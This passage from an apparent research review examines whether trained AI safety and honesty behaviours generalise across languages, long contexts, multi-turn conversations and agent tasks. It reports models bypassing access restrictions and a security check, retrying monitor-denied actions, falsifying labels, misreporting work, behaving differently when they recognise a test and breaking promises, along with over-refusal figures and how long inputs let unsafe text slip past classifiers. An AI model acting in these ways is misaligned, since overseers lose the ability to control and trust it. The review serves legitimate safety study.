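| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. The larger model's results support this, because it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian after English training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the smaller model did better in the less-resourced languages after English training than after training in all 12, even though the English data were only a twelfth as large.

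In both models, English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. Pretraining had presumably connected words for the same thing in different languages, so a refusal learned in English could extend to the others. However, the test was easier than it looks because the starting models had once learned to refuse, and the new examples may have mainly revived that behaviour.

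These 12 languages also have far more text than many others. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training on high-resource languages alone left Gemma-2-9B-it giving harmful answers to only 1.16% of requests in a multilingual test. But *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages, whether translated literally or adapted to the local culture, were only weakly connected to the internal representations that models use for safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the weak connection causes missed refusals.

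*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) studied refusal directions, which are patterns of internal activity associated with refusing, in languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages where a model already refused at least fairly well also influenced its refusals in many other languages, while those from languages where it refused very poorly had no reliable effect in any language. Similar directions in two languages did not reliably mean that refusals would transfer between them.

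### From conversation to computer use

A model that operates a computer can do harm by clicking, typing or opening files, without writing a harmful sentence. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model for this work, using 2,740 demonstrations. Of these, 2,199 were ordinary tasks, and in another 460 the agent noticed a hazard, such as a fake website, and finished the task safely. Only 81, about 3%, were refusals.

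Kang and colleagues measured ordinary task success on the OSWorld test and attack avoidance on the OS-BLIND test, where the user's instructions look harmless but carrying them out in that situation would cause harm. The table compares models trained on different mixtures of demonstrations for the same number of steps.

| Demonstrations | Task success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
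| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Removing the 81 refusals from the full mixture cut attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Kang and colleagues point out that the original model presumably knew how to phrase a refusal. But the completed tasks it was then trained on included no examples of when to stop working.

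The effect is surprisingly broad. The refusals taught the agent to stop when a request was openly harmful or couldn't be completed safely, whereas the instructions in OS-BLIND look innocent. The agent may have learned to look for harm in the situation as well as in the request. But it could also score well by abandoning tasks too readily or failing at them for unrelated reasons, since both count the same as a deliberate refusal. Task success stayed close to 49%, so the agent had not begun to refuse everything. When extra refusals replaced the hazard demonstrations, attack avoidance hardly changed, but task success fell to 43.2%.

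The refusals largely persisted after further training. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised task success to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance by only two percentage points, to 64.3%.

### When mathematical reasoning weakens refusals

Training unrelated to harm can sometimes weaken refusals much more. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems. They used two versions of the data with the same problems and final solutions, but only one included long chains of thought in which the solver explored possibilities, backtracked and checked its work.

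Both versions of fine-tuning made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, but the increase was much larger with long reasoning, so the forgetting that any fine-tuning can cause can't be the whole explanation. Before fine-tuning, the models often gave short refusals. After training with long reasoning, they tended to begin with a warning, supply a harmless purpose for the request, and then answer it. Simple text-matching rules detected this kind of self-justification in 6.3% of responses before fine-tuning, 31.0% after training without long reasoning, and 67.3% after training with it.

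Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles, which is useful for solving mathematics problems, and that this habit spread to requests they should have refused. If so, the weaker refusals are also a case of generalisation. Self-justification and harmful answers increased together during training, with a correlation of 0.979, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The long solutions also gave the models much more text to imitate, so the amount of training may have contributed.

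The experiment started from pretrained models, whose refusals came from ordinary text, so it doesn't show how well refusals would survive if a developer had trained the models to refuse. It also doesn't show that reasoning always weakens refusals, because a developer can train a model to reason about when to refuse.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI had used that approach in its o1 and o3 models, which learned to consult a written policy in their chain of thought and then decide whether to comply. But the decision still depended heavily on how the request sounded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which o3 answered one technical request and refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious language. (A different Yuan led the experiments on nested functions.)

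Their alternative, safe-completion training, teaches a model to judge its own answer. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of reply. It can answer fully if the request is harmless, give only general information if the details could be dangerous, or decline and suggest something safer. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

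*r* = *h* × *s*

The values below are invented to show how this works for a request that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some details that are too specific | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

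The model gets no reward for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for a safe refusal that offers nothing else. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations, so the model can still get a good reward when it has to decline.

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model safer than the other on requests with unclear intentions and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but the scale favours this model because it gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

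Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

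The automatic grader did rate slightly more of the new model's replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour as unsafe. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less serious, since the new model's unsafe replies were less harmful on average. OpenAI also used the method in GPT-5, which did better than o3 on safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the method's effect.

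Judging the answer rather than the request should, in principle, make a norm easier to extend, because users can ask for the same dangerous instructions in countless ways but the instructions vary much less. The improvement on requests with unclear intentions fits this idea. But the test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare the two methods separately on unfamiliar languages or settings.

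### Does the reason extend further than the response?

The OpenAI comparison can't show whether explaining a norm helps a model generalise it. The refusal-trained model probably learned to reason about the policy too, as o3 had, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of what the training rewarded.

Kim and Kim tested models on plainly harmful questions and on four harder test sets that included disguised requests, which allows a more direct comparison. The table shows the average share of requests that each model answered, so lower is better.

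| Training replies | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 25% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Stock refusal and reason | 21% | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| Reason | 20% | 15% | 13% | 15% |

Adding a reason to the stock refusal helped Mistral refuse many more of these requests, helped Llama and Gemma a little, and made no real difference to Qwen. But Llama and Mistral got no better at recognising harmless questions unless the stock refusal was removed. This is probably because a model trained on stock refusals commits to refusing or answering in its first few words, before it has written anything about the request. After training with stock refusals, Llama's first word was much more predictable, for both harmful questions and their harmless look-alikes.

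Reasons also worked better when they were specific. When the training replies said that counterfeiting money is illegal, Llama answered 75% of the harmless questions, compared with 63% when they said only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Llama did at least as well on harmless questions when Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, so longer replies don't explain the benefit of reasons.

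Teaching the reason therefore seems to help a model apply the norm more accurately to new wording, although the gain on disguised requests varied widely between models. It is unknown whether this also helps with new languages or computer use. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on refusals in different languages but did not vary the reasons, and Kang and colleagues varied the number of refusals but did not test different explanations.

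## Do safety behaviours hold in long documents, conversations and tasks?

Most of the refusal tests in the last section used one short request and one reply. In practice, models also handle long documents, conversations and tasks, and each is long in a different way. A long document may surround a harmful request with other text. In a long conversation, the request may come late, and the user may spread their purpose over several messages, mixed with the model's own replies. A long task may give the model several chances to do harm, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one.

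### Long documents

Many developers pair a language model with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers train these classifiers almost entirely on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 of them on short unsafe passages surrounded by harmless text from Wikipedia. They varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, placed the unsafe passage at five points, and used Wikipedia text that was either random or on a related topic. The table shows how often the classifiers detected the unsafe passage.

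| Words in total | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 classifiers | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |

The average fell at every step, although a few classifiers did slightly better at the longest length than at the one before. Accuracy on safe texts hardly changed on average, which suggests that most classifiers increasingly labelled everything safe as the text grew, rather than simply guessing more. However, WildGuard gave no usable answer about 40% of the time at the longest length, and the researchers counted these cases as wrong.

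A classifier might fail because the text is long or because the unsafe passage makes up so little of it. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with ordinary filler, so dilution seems to be the main cause. But the copies also give the classifier many chances to detect the passage, so this test may understate how much length alone affects detection of a single passage.

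The explanation fits the way attention spreads over more tokens as an input grows. In six classifiers examined internally, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. Restricting the classifiers to the unsafe passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Strengthening attention to the passage eightfold in a small set of attention heads raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads did not help. So attention affects detection, but those heads account for only a small part of the loss. A simpler remedy is to divide a long text into chunks and check each one.

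*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models that had to respond to an instruction, rather than only label a text as the classifiers above did. Each of the 1,543 test cases combined an instruction that could lead to a harmful answer with one or more web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. Each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after them, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. For comparison, each model also received the instruction alone.

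All 16 models did worse with the document, but the scoring was also stricter because each model had two chances to fail. The last column shows the expected score if the document made no difference and the two answers were independent. Two answers to the same instruction usually agree more often than independent answers would, so the stricter scoring probably lowered scores by less than the column indicates.

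| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Expected from scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 77% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 40% | 54% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 13% | 55% |

The scoring could explain all of Mixtral's drop, but not the drops for the other three models. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the best scores among the open models on short instructions and one of the worst with documents, so a short test would not have predicted its low score with documents. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

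Lu and colleagues also tested whether length or subject matter caused the problem. They compared relevant documents with random words and irrelevant documents of the same length, and all four models were least safe with the relevant ones. They then cut 200 long documents down to their most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, but adding more made little difference. The Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew.

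Most of the GPT-4o models' failure came from combining a harmful instruction with a document on the same subject, which made them less likely to refuse. Only the Llama models clearly failed to generalise to longer inputs. Some instructions, such as a request for a summary, are hard to carry out harmfully without the document, which may also explain part of the difference in refusals with and without one.

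Training on safety examples with long contexts can help. A different project, also called *LongSafety* (2024), fine-tuned models this way and made them safer without making them worse at ordinary tasks. The improvement extended to some degree to other tasks and lengths.

### Long conversations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts, each with a single reply. The model could hold a coherent conversation even though the fine-tuning examples contained none, and adding only 30 dialogues greatly improved this ability. Pretraining had presumably taught the model how conversations work, so it needed few examples to hold one as an assistant.

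This improvement in ordinary conversation doesn't show that refusals extend as easily. The 1,000 examples included 13 replies that declined all or part of a harmful request and explained why. After this training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. All 30 were single prompts rather than longer conversations.

In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) generated 6,300 conversations between seven language models and simulated users who were trying to get harmful answers. The conversations had a maximum of five, six or seven turns, and a conversation counted as harmful if at least one reply was harmful. They concluded that safety declines almost linearly as conversations get longer.

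That conclusion rests on three conversation lengths, and it doesn't show that the models became more likely to fail per turn as a conversation went on. A longer conversation, like a longer calculation, gives a model more chances to fail. A constant risk of 1.17% per turn would produce almost the same figures.

| Maximum number of turns | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations, observed | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
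| Harmful conversations, constant risk per turn | 5.7% | 6.8% | 7.9% |

There is slight evidence that safety behaviour weakens in Microsoft's Phi-3 models as conversations get longer. Their rate rose from 6.6% to 11.5%, compared with the roughly 9.1% expected if the risk had stayed constant. Jindal and colleagues observed that these models tended to refuse early in a conversation but not later. But the results cover only about 600 conversations at each length, so the difference could be due to chance.

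### Training on one turn, testing on many

If refusals depended only on what the user wants, a developer could teach them with single requests and expect them to hold in conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tried to train refusals of this kind. (A different Li led the experiments with bracket-judging transformers.) They fine-tuned five models with 1 to 27 billion weights on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. They then tested the models in seven kinds of conversation where a user pursued a harmful goal over several turns. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, for methods that all used the same 400 requests and replies. The second column averages the seven tests, and a dash means there is no comparable figure for false refusals.

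| Training | Conversations with a harmful reply | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 5.5% |
| Imitating the safe replies | 60.3% | – |
| Standard preference training | 58.9% | – |
| W-DOOR, an earlier method | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| TRACE, alternative setting | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| TRACE, main setting | 27.1% | 17.2% |

The main setting tripled false refusals, so the model may just have learned to refuse more of everything. The alternative setting is evidence against this, because it produced about as many false refusals as W-DOOR but only about half as many harmful conversations.

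The same examples can therefore produce very different generalisation depending on how a model learns from them. One reason may be that TRACE puts more weight on the opening words of a refusal. It first scores each word of a safe reply by how much more probable the word is under the original model than under a copy that no longer refuses. Then, working back from the last word, it adds a fraction of the next word's total to each word's score. Suppose "I", "cannot" and "help" have scores of 0.2, 2 and 0.4, and the fraction is one half. The totals are 0.4 for "help", 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 for "cannot" and 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3 for "I". "I" now counts for much more because it leads into a refusal. Without these additions, the share of harmful conversations rose from 27% to 44%. TRACE also lowers the probability of selected words in the harmful replies and of likely substitutes for them.

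Li and colleagues prove a limit on how many harmful replies to expect in a conversation, which shows what the transfer from one turn to many depends on:

*R* ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − *e*^(2ε − Δ))] *B* + *L*

*R* is the expected number of harmful replies. *B* measures how likely the original model would be to write something harmful at the points the trained model's conversations reach. A point is covered if some training request has the same harmful purpose and training has reduced the probability of harmful output there by a factor of at least *e*^Δ. ρ is the share of *B* that comes from covered points, and *L* is any increase in risk at uncovered points.

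The proof assumes that when a conversation and a training request have the same harmful purpose, the probability of a harmful next word differs between them by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The limit depends heavily on ε. If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2 and *L* is zero, the limit is 31% of *B* when ε is 0, 49% when ε is 0.5, and all of *B* when ε is 1, so at that point training on single requests provides no guarantee.

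This assumption is close to assuming systematicity, because it treats the user's purpose as a part that has roughly the same effect whether it is stated in one sentence or emerges over a long exchange. The experiments suggest this is partly true. After the training, an average of 29% of conversations across the five models still contained a harmful reply, compared with about 52% for the best earlier method on each model. On the hardest of the seven tests, Qwen-3.5-9B failed in 77% of conversations.

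The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. In the published tables, the original versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B have identical scores on all seven tests, which looks like a copying error. Some results for the earlier methods also repeat across models.

### Does the norm fail, or does the model lose track?

Models also do worse at harmless tasks when the instructions arrive in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving task, giving them either full instructions at the start or details spread over a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in conversation. The models' ability fell somewhat, but their reliability fell much more. After a model made a mistake, it usually didn't recover.

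Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models could still do the tasks but misunderstood what the user wanted. A method aimed at this misunderstanding recovered much of the lost performance.

A harmful answer late in a conversation could have the same cause. A model that doesn't connect the user's messages may miss a purpose that it would refuse to serve if the user stated it outright. More refusal training would then be the wrong remedy, because the model would already refuse when the purpose was clear and would fail only to infer it from separate messages.

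The TRACE results suggest that losing track of the conversation is only part of the explanation. The training contained no conversations, so it probably did little to teach the models to keep track of one, yet the share of harmful conversations fell by about half. The models must therefore already have had enough information to refuse in many of those conversations. However, a model that is more willing to refuse also needs less information to do so, and some of the remaining failures may well come from losing track. A more direct test would stop a conversation just before the harmful reply and ask the model what the user was trying to achieve.

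### Long tasks

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can do harm even when nobody asks for anything harmful. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SAGE, tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, an agent reviews a building permit whose records show that a fire inspection is still pending. One agent read the records, reported that it had found no problem, and moved the permit to its final stage.

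An automatic judge rated 47.1% of all runs unsafe. The rate ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to over 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. For long-horizon instability, in which an agent becomes unreliable over many steps, the rate was 71.5%, the second highest of 16 kinds of risk. The judge was not very precise. It agreed with individual human reviewers 78% of the time, though the reviewers agreed with each other only 80% of the time.

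Runs in the main test lasted at most four turns, so the researchers repeated 180 scenarios with five models and a limit of ten turns, keeping everything else the same. The last column shows what the unsafe rate would be if every turn carried the same risk.

| Kind of risk | Four turns | Ten turns | Ten turns, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 180 scenarios | 43.3% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Long-horizon instability | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
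| Drifting from the original goal | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| The other 14 kinds | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |

In this controlled comparison, longer runs exposed more failures. But the increase for long-horizon instability was only six unsafe runs, out of the 35 scenarios that the percentages imply. All the rates were well below what a constant risk per turn would produce, partly because some runs ended before the limit and partly because scenarios that are difficult for an agent tend to go wrong early. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, 55% had gone wrong within the first two turns. A short test would therefore catch many of these failures, though even ten turns is very short compared with tasks that last for hours or days.

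Evidence about much longer tasks comes mainly from incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing safety tests had not revealed.

In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked around a security check that had stopped it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, even though nobody would have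 approved the result.

OpenAI paused access, created new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that some failures in long tasks, as in long conversations, come from the model losing track of a norm it would otherwise follow.

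In the incident with the security check, the model said in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check, so forgetting doesn't explain what it did. In both incidents, it seems to have treated a restriction as an obstacle to completing the task. Ren and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for the weaker refusals of models trained on long mathematical solutions.

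The incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often, because OpenAI published neither the number of runs nor a comparison with shorter tasks. OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was closer to an experiment, but the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, and the test covered the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

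## Do honesty norms extend beyond the situations in which they were taught?

An agent that works alone for hours has to tell the truth about what it did, because nobody watched it work. If a coding agent couldn't run its tests, it should admit it doesn't know whether the code works, and it shouldn't claim the tests passed. If it has already made that claim, it should own up when the user asks. Developers train these three behaviours (admitting ignorance, not deceiving the user, and reporting its own misconduct) in different ways, and the evidence that they carry over to new situations also differs.

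### Admitting ignorance

A model can decline a question because it doesn't know the answer or because answering would be harmful. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One training set taught the models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and another taught them to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. The table shows how Llama did on general-knowledge questions, and how often it refused the harmless look-alikes, after different kinds of training.

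| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Knowledge | 52% | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Safety | 49% | 19% | 32% | 12% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57% | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42% | 8% | 50% | 75% |

Knowledge training more than halved the wrong answers, though right answers fell by about as much. Safety training also made Llama decline more general-knowledge questions, but almost all the extra refusals replaced right answers, so Llama got no better at declining the questions it would have answered wrongly. Gemma also lost mostly right answers after safety training, while Qwen lost more wrong answers than right ones.

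The order of training mattered in all three models. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses answers of every kind. The last stage of training may also have the most effect. The safety data included practice with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and later knowledge training may have undone what the models learned from it, as narrow fine-tuning undid earlier learning in SCAN.

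Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions to find out what the two kinds of refusal share inside a model. One question might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two keep the wording but change the target so the model can safely answer. For each kind of refusal, subtracting the model's activity on the answerable version from its activity on the refused version gives a refusal direction.

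The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were similar, at 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. A classifier trained to separate refused from answered safety questions also sorted 81–86% of the knowledge questions correctly, but one trained on knowledge questions sorted only 58–63% of the safety questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last layers, where knowledge refusals favoured words about what is currently available and safety refusals favoured words about law and privacy.

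So the models seem to have a general mechanism for declining and to determine the reason late. That would explain why safety training can increase refusals without improving the models' judgement about what they know. But a request for a nonexistent person's phone number also sounds intrusive, so the models may have declined some knowledge questions partly on safety grounds, which would exaggerate the overlap. All the questions were single, short prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model admits ignorance halfway through a long task.

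Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates, or confidently makes false statements, markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations where users had flagged mistakes, the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model can make fewer mistakes because it has learned more facts, without becoming any more likely to acknowledge when it lacks an answer.

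### Not deceiving the user

Small amounts of honesty training have had modest effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports tests of agents that had a reason to lie, in situations kept out of their training. One model deceived in 21% of cases before training, 17–18% after training that favoured honesty, and 23–25% after training that favoured business results. The experiment used little data and two random seeds, so a larger effort might achieve more.

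OpenAI made a much larger effort with Astra. It trained the model on many varied examples of how its written principles apply, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks. It then tested Astra in situations outside that training. OpenAI wrote the first two tests in the table after training finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the third.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
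|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a monitor had denied | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The first two tests are mostly about obeying restrictions. Astra also did better on OpenAI's direct tests of honesty, though it is less clear how new the situations in those tests were. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out of its final message.

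These differences are large, but they don't measure the effect of honesty training alone, because OpenAI had also changed the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. A controlled comparison would need two copies of Astra that differed only in their honesty training.

Astra still falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's research task, and it sometimes repeated a false claim when a human asked about it afterwards. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the explanation almost certainly reduced falsification.

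The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar effect when it gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated network. Astra went outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to deceive software developers. After the institute ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra could follow the norm but didn't always apply it when the instructions didn't state it.

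### When the model recognises a test

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might not behave well elsewhere. Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41% of runs at its second-highest effort setting and 51% at its highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are little evidence of how well aligned Astra is.

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, which is 53% fewer. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain Astra's advantage.

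Astra might still have recognised tests without writing it down. The chain of thought was also used to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the monitor missed misbehaviour, rather than because Astra misbehaved less.

Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then complete a coding task that the tool would make easier. The researchers took a version of the model from late in reinforcement learning and trained it further on invented documents, which stated that its grader valued finished tasks over honesty. After this training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time, far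 more often than when the documents stated the opposite. Its honesty depended heavily on what it expected a grader to reward, which an ordinary test would not have revealed.

### Owning up

The clearest case of an honesty norm extending to distant situations comes from training models to admit mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer, then admitted it was false when the user asked whether it was true. In the rest, the model gave a correct answer and confirmed it.

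The test tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns and involved tools or long dialogues with a user. The model's instructions gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, it had to plan a day trip for the user while arranging to indefinitely share the user's location with an outside email address. Li and colleagues then questioned the model about its aims.

The F1 score used to measure detection reaches 1 only if a model admits every secret objective and never admits one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to tell instead made no difference to how much it revealed.

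The training examples fit both a narrow rule, that the model should say whether its last factual answer was true, and a broader one, that it should report truthfully on itself. Two further experiments help explain why the model extended the behaviour so broadly.

In the first, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as text, so it never learned to produce them. After this training, the model revealed no details of its secret objectives in any task. The behaviour spread widely only when the model was trained to give the false answers as well as admit to them.

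The second used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, so its beliefs differed from the facts. When Li and colleagues trained it to call its mistaken answers false, which was accurate but contrary to its apparent beliefs, most of the effect disappeared. When they trained it to call those answers true, much of the effect returned. The model seems to have carried over a habit of reporting what it believes, which is closer to honesty than a habit of labelling facts correctly.

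The test was easier than finding a model's own hidden motives, because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions. The fine-tuned model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Confessing also meant disobeying an order to keep quiet, and the training had made the model more disobedient in general. On a separate test of conflicting instructions, it followed the higher-priority instruction 61% of the time, compared with 72% before the training. Li and colleagues doubt that this disobedience is the main explanation for the confessions, but did not rule it out.

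Admitting misconduct did not reduce it either. The fine-tuned model carried out its secret objectives about as often as before and evaded a monitor just as well.

OpenAI has also trained models to confess, using separate rewards for an answer and for a report on it. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, a model such as GPT-5 Thinking first answers normally, then writes a report on how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was unsure about. OpenAI rewards the report only for its honesty. A model that admits to cheating therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating, which it could lose if a single reward covered both the answer and the report.

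*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that misbehaviour rarely went unconfessed with this method. It also describes work at Anthropic in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat improved its reports about itself. Training one kind of honesty can therefore improve another, though the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 shows that a model can report truthfully and still act secretively.

### When narrow training spreads too far

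Honesty taught with a few hundred examples can spread to distant situations, but so can bad behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes it praising dictators and recommending crimes. The model also lied about matters of fact. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

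Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way. A second set of control models, trained on the same insecure code but with the user requesting it for a security course, mostly did not change either. The effect therefore depended on both the code and what the request implied about the model's purpose.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions selected for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, and its largest change, 23 percentage points, was on a test of deception. Only two of the open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each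 had more than 200 billion weights.

The misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint where they were still no more misaligned than the comparison copies. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned. Both results can hold if the last part of the improvement on the task comes with the broader misalignment.

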